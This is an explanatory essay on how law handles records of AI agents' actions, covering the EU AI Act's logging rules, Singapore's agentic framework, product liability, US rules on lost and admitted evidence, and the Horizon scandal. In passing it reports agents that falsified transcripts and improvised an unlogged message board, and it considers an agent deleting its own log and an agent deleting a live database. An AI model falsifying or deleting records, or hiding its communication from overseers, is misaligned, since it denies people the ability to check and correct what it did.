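These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

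Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose developers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. But its developer would probably want to replace the underlying model before then, and to stay exempt would have to argue that the new model was not a significant change.

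The amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes that describe what the bodies certifying high-risk systems are qualified to assess, but being listed there does not make agents high-risk.

Breaking the logging rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Union's amendments also strengthen the AI Office, which supervises systems built on their developer's own general-purpose model, such as a model company's own agent. The amendments allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if such a company ignores a formal demand for information. The AI Office has five years to bring a case, but the company may lawfully delete its logs after six months.

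Another article of the Act would help with counterfactual replay. After a serious incident, the developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop a developer from quietly patching a high-risk agent before anyone can rerun it, but it doesn't require the developer to keep a working copy permanently.

### What Article 12 omits

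The records Article 12 requires are meant to show whether a system is working safely. The article doesn't mention the wording of instructions, who wrote them, or which ones the agent had received when it acted.

If the purchasing agent were high-risk, its developer could log only that a task started at 13:58:04, that the agent read an email and called the contract tool, and that the call succeeded at 14:02:50. The developer could argue that this was enough to monitor the system. The log would show when the agent bought the sponsorship, but not the spending cap, the phrase "whatever it takes" or the organiser's text.

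*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which typically hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and proposes a minimum set of records to cover these.

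That is a generous reading of Article 12, which requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A regulator could accept it, on the ground that tracing an agent's behaviour requires seeing the instructions it was given. The regulator could equally accept the developer's short log. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how the article applies, and these could settle the question before any court does.

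The Act lists specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act does not require the logs of any other kind of system to identify a person.

Deployers must also assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee a high-risk system. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what they have the power to decide, which events trigger an intervention, and what happened when the system misbehaved. A deployer that kept these records would have much of the approval history that a court needs, although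 Article 12 doesn't explicitly require that history.

### Singapore's framework and American state laws

Singapore has gone further on what records should contain, but only as advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to give each one its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. They should record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and clearly record any authority that a user delegates to it. A user should not be able to give an agent more power than the user has.

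A court would want similar information about authority. The framework also recommends logging each step of a task and the exchanges between agents, so that investigators can find the point of failure. It warns that these logs are hard to use because they are so large, and suggests prioritizing risky activities such as payments and database changes.

After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA issued a version in May that lists logging among an agent's core components. Its advice on OpenClaw, the free agent software behind MJ Rathbun, is to ensure all of an agent's actions are "logged and attributable". The new version also describes how the software company Dayos handles its own IT requests. Its agent deals with simple ones, such as password resets, without an engineer. It records its reasoning and a confidence score for each one, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.

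The January version sets no retention period and no penalties. It also has no provision for keeping the exact wording of a user's request, so a company could follow all of it and still be unable to show the original wording that "whatever it takes" replaced or added to.

American state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a bad contract would fall far short of it.

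Unlike a log, an incident report is written after the harm. The developer writes it from whatever records it happened to keep, and usually has no access to the deployer's standing instructions. California's employment regulations are more useful. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That would cover an agent that screens applicants, but not one that buys sponsorships.

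### Disclosure and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes withholding a record risky. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law.

Suppose a family's home agent switches on the oven while everyone is out, and the kitchen burns. The oven's app shows a command from the agent at 15:10. The family sues the agent's developer.

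Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The app's record and proof that nobody was home would probably be enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the raw log runs to 40,000 lines. The developer can also request the family's messages under Article 9.

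Article 10 leaves the family with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the product defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the family proves a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

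The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. Its best evidence might be an instruction record showing that a teenager had messaged the agent from school and told it to preheat the oven. Without that record, the developer would have trouble proving that anyone gave the instruction.

Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that never logged the agent's instructions has nothing to disclose, so it may not have failed to disclose anything. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the directive, partly closes this gap by treating a product as non-compliant if the law required it to have a means of logging and it has none. For a high-risk system, a missing log could therefore lead to a presumption of defect once Article 12 applies. No logging requirement applies to an ordinary home agent, so the family would have to rely on the rule about excessive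 difficulty.

The directive would not help the shop owner. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for business, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. It therefore doesn't cover a company's unwanted contract or the deletion of PocketOS's live database.

### The 2019 proposal and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

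In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed a rule that would have addressed missing logs. Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, recommended "logging by design", which would require producers to equip a technology to record its operation if such information was typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks had materialised. The duty would depend on the cost of logging, the size of the risk, whether there were other ways to get the information, and the effect on other people's rights.

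If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the facts that the missing information would have proved. The defendant could rebut that presumption. An operator who had to pay because the product couldn't keep logs could recover the money from the producer.

The case for this rule is mostly about incentives. Suppose a deployer expects claims of 100,000 euros each, and claimants would win 60% of them with a good log but only 30% without one (these figures are invented). Keeping a log then raises the deployer's expected cost per claim from 30,000 to 60,000 euros, so a cynical deployer will not keep one. If a missing log reverses the burden of proof and claimants win 80% of those cases, the expected cost without a log rises to 80,000 euros per claim, and the deployer is better off keeping one.

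The rule works less well after the harm has occurred. A deployer who has read the log and is certain to lose if it is produced would still prefer to destroy it and face an 80% chance of losing, so a legislature would need separate penalties for destroying records.

It is also hard to know what to presume from a missing log when several parties could be at fault. If the home agent's log is missing, it might have shown a design fault or an instruction from the family. The experts' rule suits a claim against whoever was responsible for the logging, but it would be unfair to use it against a developer when a deployer had switched the logging off.

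The Commission took up part of this idea in 2022 in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant who refused had breached the relevant duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend on national rules of evidence, which differ a good deal.

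### Lost records in American courts

In American federal courts, the consequences of losing electronic evidence depend mainly on Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A court applying it to the purchasing agent's log would work through these questions:

1. Did the owner have to preserve the log because a lawsuit had begun or was reasonably foreseeable?
2. Did the owner lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
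3. Is it impossible to restore the log or replace it from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the owner intend to deprive the other side of the evidence?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule provides no sanction. If the loss was careless but harmed the organiser's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the organiser tell the jury about the missing log. The judge can instruct the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable to the owner, or decide the whole case against the owner, only if the owner intended to deprive the organiser of the log.

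Automatic deletion is the most likely way for an agent's log to disappear. Google lost staff chats this way while Epic Games was suing it over its app store, because it let employees decide whether to save chats that its system otherwise erased after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep the evidence out of the case. He told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

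A shop is in a much better position if its routine schedule deleted the emails and price lists before anyone expected a lawsuit. If the owner had refused to pay in the first week and the deletion had continued, the court would ask why nobody stopped it.

Rule 37(e) covers only records that existed and were lost, so it gives companies no reason to start logging. It arguably discourages logging, since a company that keeps full logs has to preserve them, search them and hand over the embarrassing parts. Breaking a separate legal duty to keep records doesn't automatically lead to sanctions under the rule, because, according to the official commentary, such a duty does not necessarily mean the party had to preserve the records for the lawsuit in question.

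Agents can tamper with records themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, where they falsified parts of the transcripts. If an agent deletes its own log after a lawsuit has begun, the company can argue that no person intended to deprive anyone of the evidence. Judges would probably ask instead whether the company had taken reasonable steps to preserve the log, given that it had let the agent delete it. On that reasoning, they would treat the deletion as careless rather than intentional, and could not impose the harshest sanctions.

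### Getting a log admitted as evidence

A party that has kept its log still has to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence. If an American federal court heard the trade-fair dispute, the owner would first have to authenticate the log, meaning show that it is what the owner says it is. The owner would need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the log genuine, such as testimony from the engineer who runs the recorder.

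A tamper-evident log is easy to authenticate, because a written certificate from a qualified person can replace testimony that the log is genuine. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed such certificates for records that an electronic process generates (Rule 902(13)) and for copies that an expert has verified, usually by comparing hashes (Rule 902(14)).

Authenticating a record does little to show that its contents are accurate. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and accuracy, because it lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that an official memo criticised the rule for this confusion but warned that abolishing it could cause trouble for "simple machine-generated evidence". Much of an agent's log, such as its step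 numbers and timestamps, is evidence of this kind.

The next obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. A timestamp in the log is usually not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The owner's cap is usually not hearsay either, because it is a command, and commands are not true or false. The owner could offer the organiser's claim that only a few places were left as evidence of what the agent had read before it signed, rather than as proof that places were scarce.

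Other entries assert facts, such as an employee's note that the owner approved the sponsorship by phone. A court can admit such an entry under the business-records exception if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, the business kept it as part of its regular activity, and making such records was the business's regular practice. The other side can still have the entry excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made was untrustworthy.

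The exception covers routine logs more readily than explanations written afterwards. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its engine driver made two days after a crash. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A log that a purchasing agent writes at each step is part of running the shop, but a report the owner asks it to write after the organiser threatens to sue looks much more like the driver's statement.

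An expert witness has to show that the methods behind an opinion are reliable. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how a party might otherwise avoid this test by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert, which the committee of judges and lawyers wanted to prevent.

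The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided to hold it until technology experts had examined it at the autumn meeting. The new draft would require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, except in unusual circumstances. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

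The rule wouldn't cover most of an agent's log, because an entry recording that the agent signed a contract at 14:02:50, for example, isn't an opinion. It would cover a program's finding that the decisive error occurred at step 9. Under the draft commentary, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output. Programs that look for decisive errors miss too many of them to meet this standard easily, but an expert's testimony about replays of the steps they picked out would have a much better chance of meeting it.

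Furman also describes a draft rule on deepfakes that the committee is holding in reserve. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The rule's definition includes text, so it could cover a log the owner had asked a chatbot to invent, but it would not cover a log the owner had altered by hand, even though that is easier to do and just as misleading.

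### The Post Office Horizon convictions

British courts have done serious harm by trusting computer records too readily. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the machine had worked properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical.

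At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

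Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Before Seema Misra's trial, her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and legislation quashed hundreds more in 2024.

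The presumption sounds reasonable because most computers are right most of the time. But prosecutors didn't pick branches at random. They picked the ones with shortfalls, and those were also the ones where a bug would show up. If *t* is the chance that theft causes a shortfall in a branch in a given month, and *b* is the chance that a bug causes one, then, leaving aside honest mistakes and the rare months with both,

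share of shortfalls caused by theft = *t* ÷ (*t* + *b*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that each month a branch has a one in 5,000 chance of a false shortfall and the same chance of a real one. Then 99.98% of branches have no false shortfall in a given month, but half of the shortfalls that reach a prosecutor are false.

An agent's log could mislead a court in the same way. A recorder might mistakenly label only one email in 10,000 as a message from the owner. Few of these errors would matter, but they would be more common than that in disputes where an owner denies having given an instruction.

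The presumption also put the burden on the people least able to meet it. Fujitsu held a more detailed audit record of branch transactions, but the Post Office often failed to obtain it or to show it to the defence. A consumer in a dispute with a company over an agent's log would similarly depend on the company for evidence. Anyone relying on such a log should at least have to disclose its known faults and who could have changed it. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

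### Mandatory logging at every hand-off

A legislature could require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another. The sending agent's software would record the full message, the authority given with it and a number shared by both agents' entries. The receiving agent's software would record what arrived. IMDA already recommends logging exchanges between agents, and *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* counts delegation among the things ordinary logs miss.

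A legal duty to keep records makes sense at hand-offs because the meaning of an instruction often changes there, and because one company's log ends there and another's begins. Under the AI Act, each company keeps the logs it controls, but nobody has to make sure that an investigator can connect them.

The cost of storage is a weak objection to a duty to keep hand-off messages between agents. A message of 2,000 words takes up about 12 kilobytes. A business whose agents made 1,000 hand-offs a day would collect about 4.4 gigabytes in a year, which would cost around nine cents a month to store at typical cloud prices. The business would spend more on staff to secure the records, remove personal data and answer requests for access. Those costs grow with the amount of text, so a duty to keep everything each agent had read before the hand-off would be much harder to justify than a duty to keep the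 message.

Small companies can't be expected to design their own logging, and lawmakers usually respond by exempting them. The EU's 2026 amendments extended several concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. But a small operator can do serious harm with an agent, and MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently one person with a computer. It would make more sense to put the duty on whoever supplies the coordinating software, and to limit it to hand-offs that carry the power to spend money, sign contracts, delete data or contact outsiders. People who run free software on their own machines could still switch the logging off, but they would at least have to do so deliberately.

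The objection about self-serving records is harder to answer. A deployer that knows a court will read its hand-offs can have every message begin "acting strictly within the user's authority". It can also move the real instruction into something the duty doesn't cover, such as a performance score. Requiring both sides to record the message helps when they belong to different companies, since the receiver has little reason to protect the sender, but not when one company runs both agents. Courts should therefore not presume, in the keeper's favour, that a mandatory log is true, because that would recreate the Horizon problem to the benefit of whoever owns the software.

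Deciding what counts as a hand-off can also be difficult. IMDA points out that one agent can call another as if it were an ordinary tool, so a shop may not know that the booking service its agent uses is itself an agent. The duty would cover only the channels that the software's designers know about, so it would have missed the message board that the Hugging Face agents improvised.
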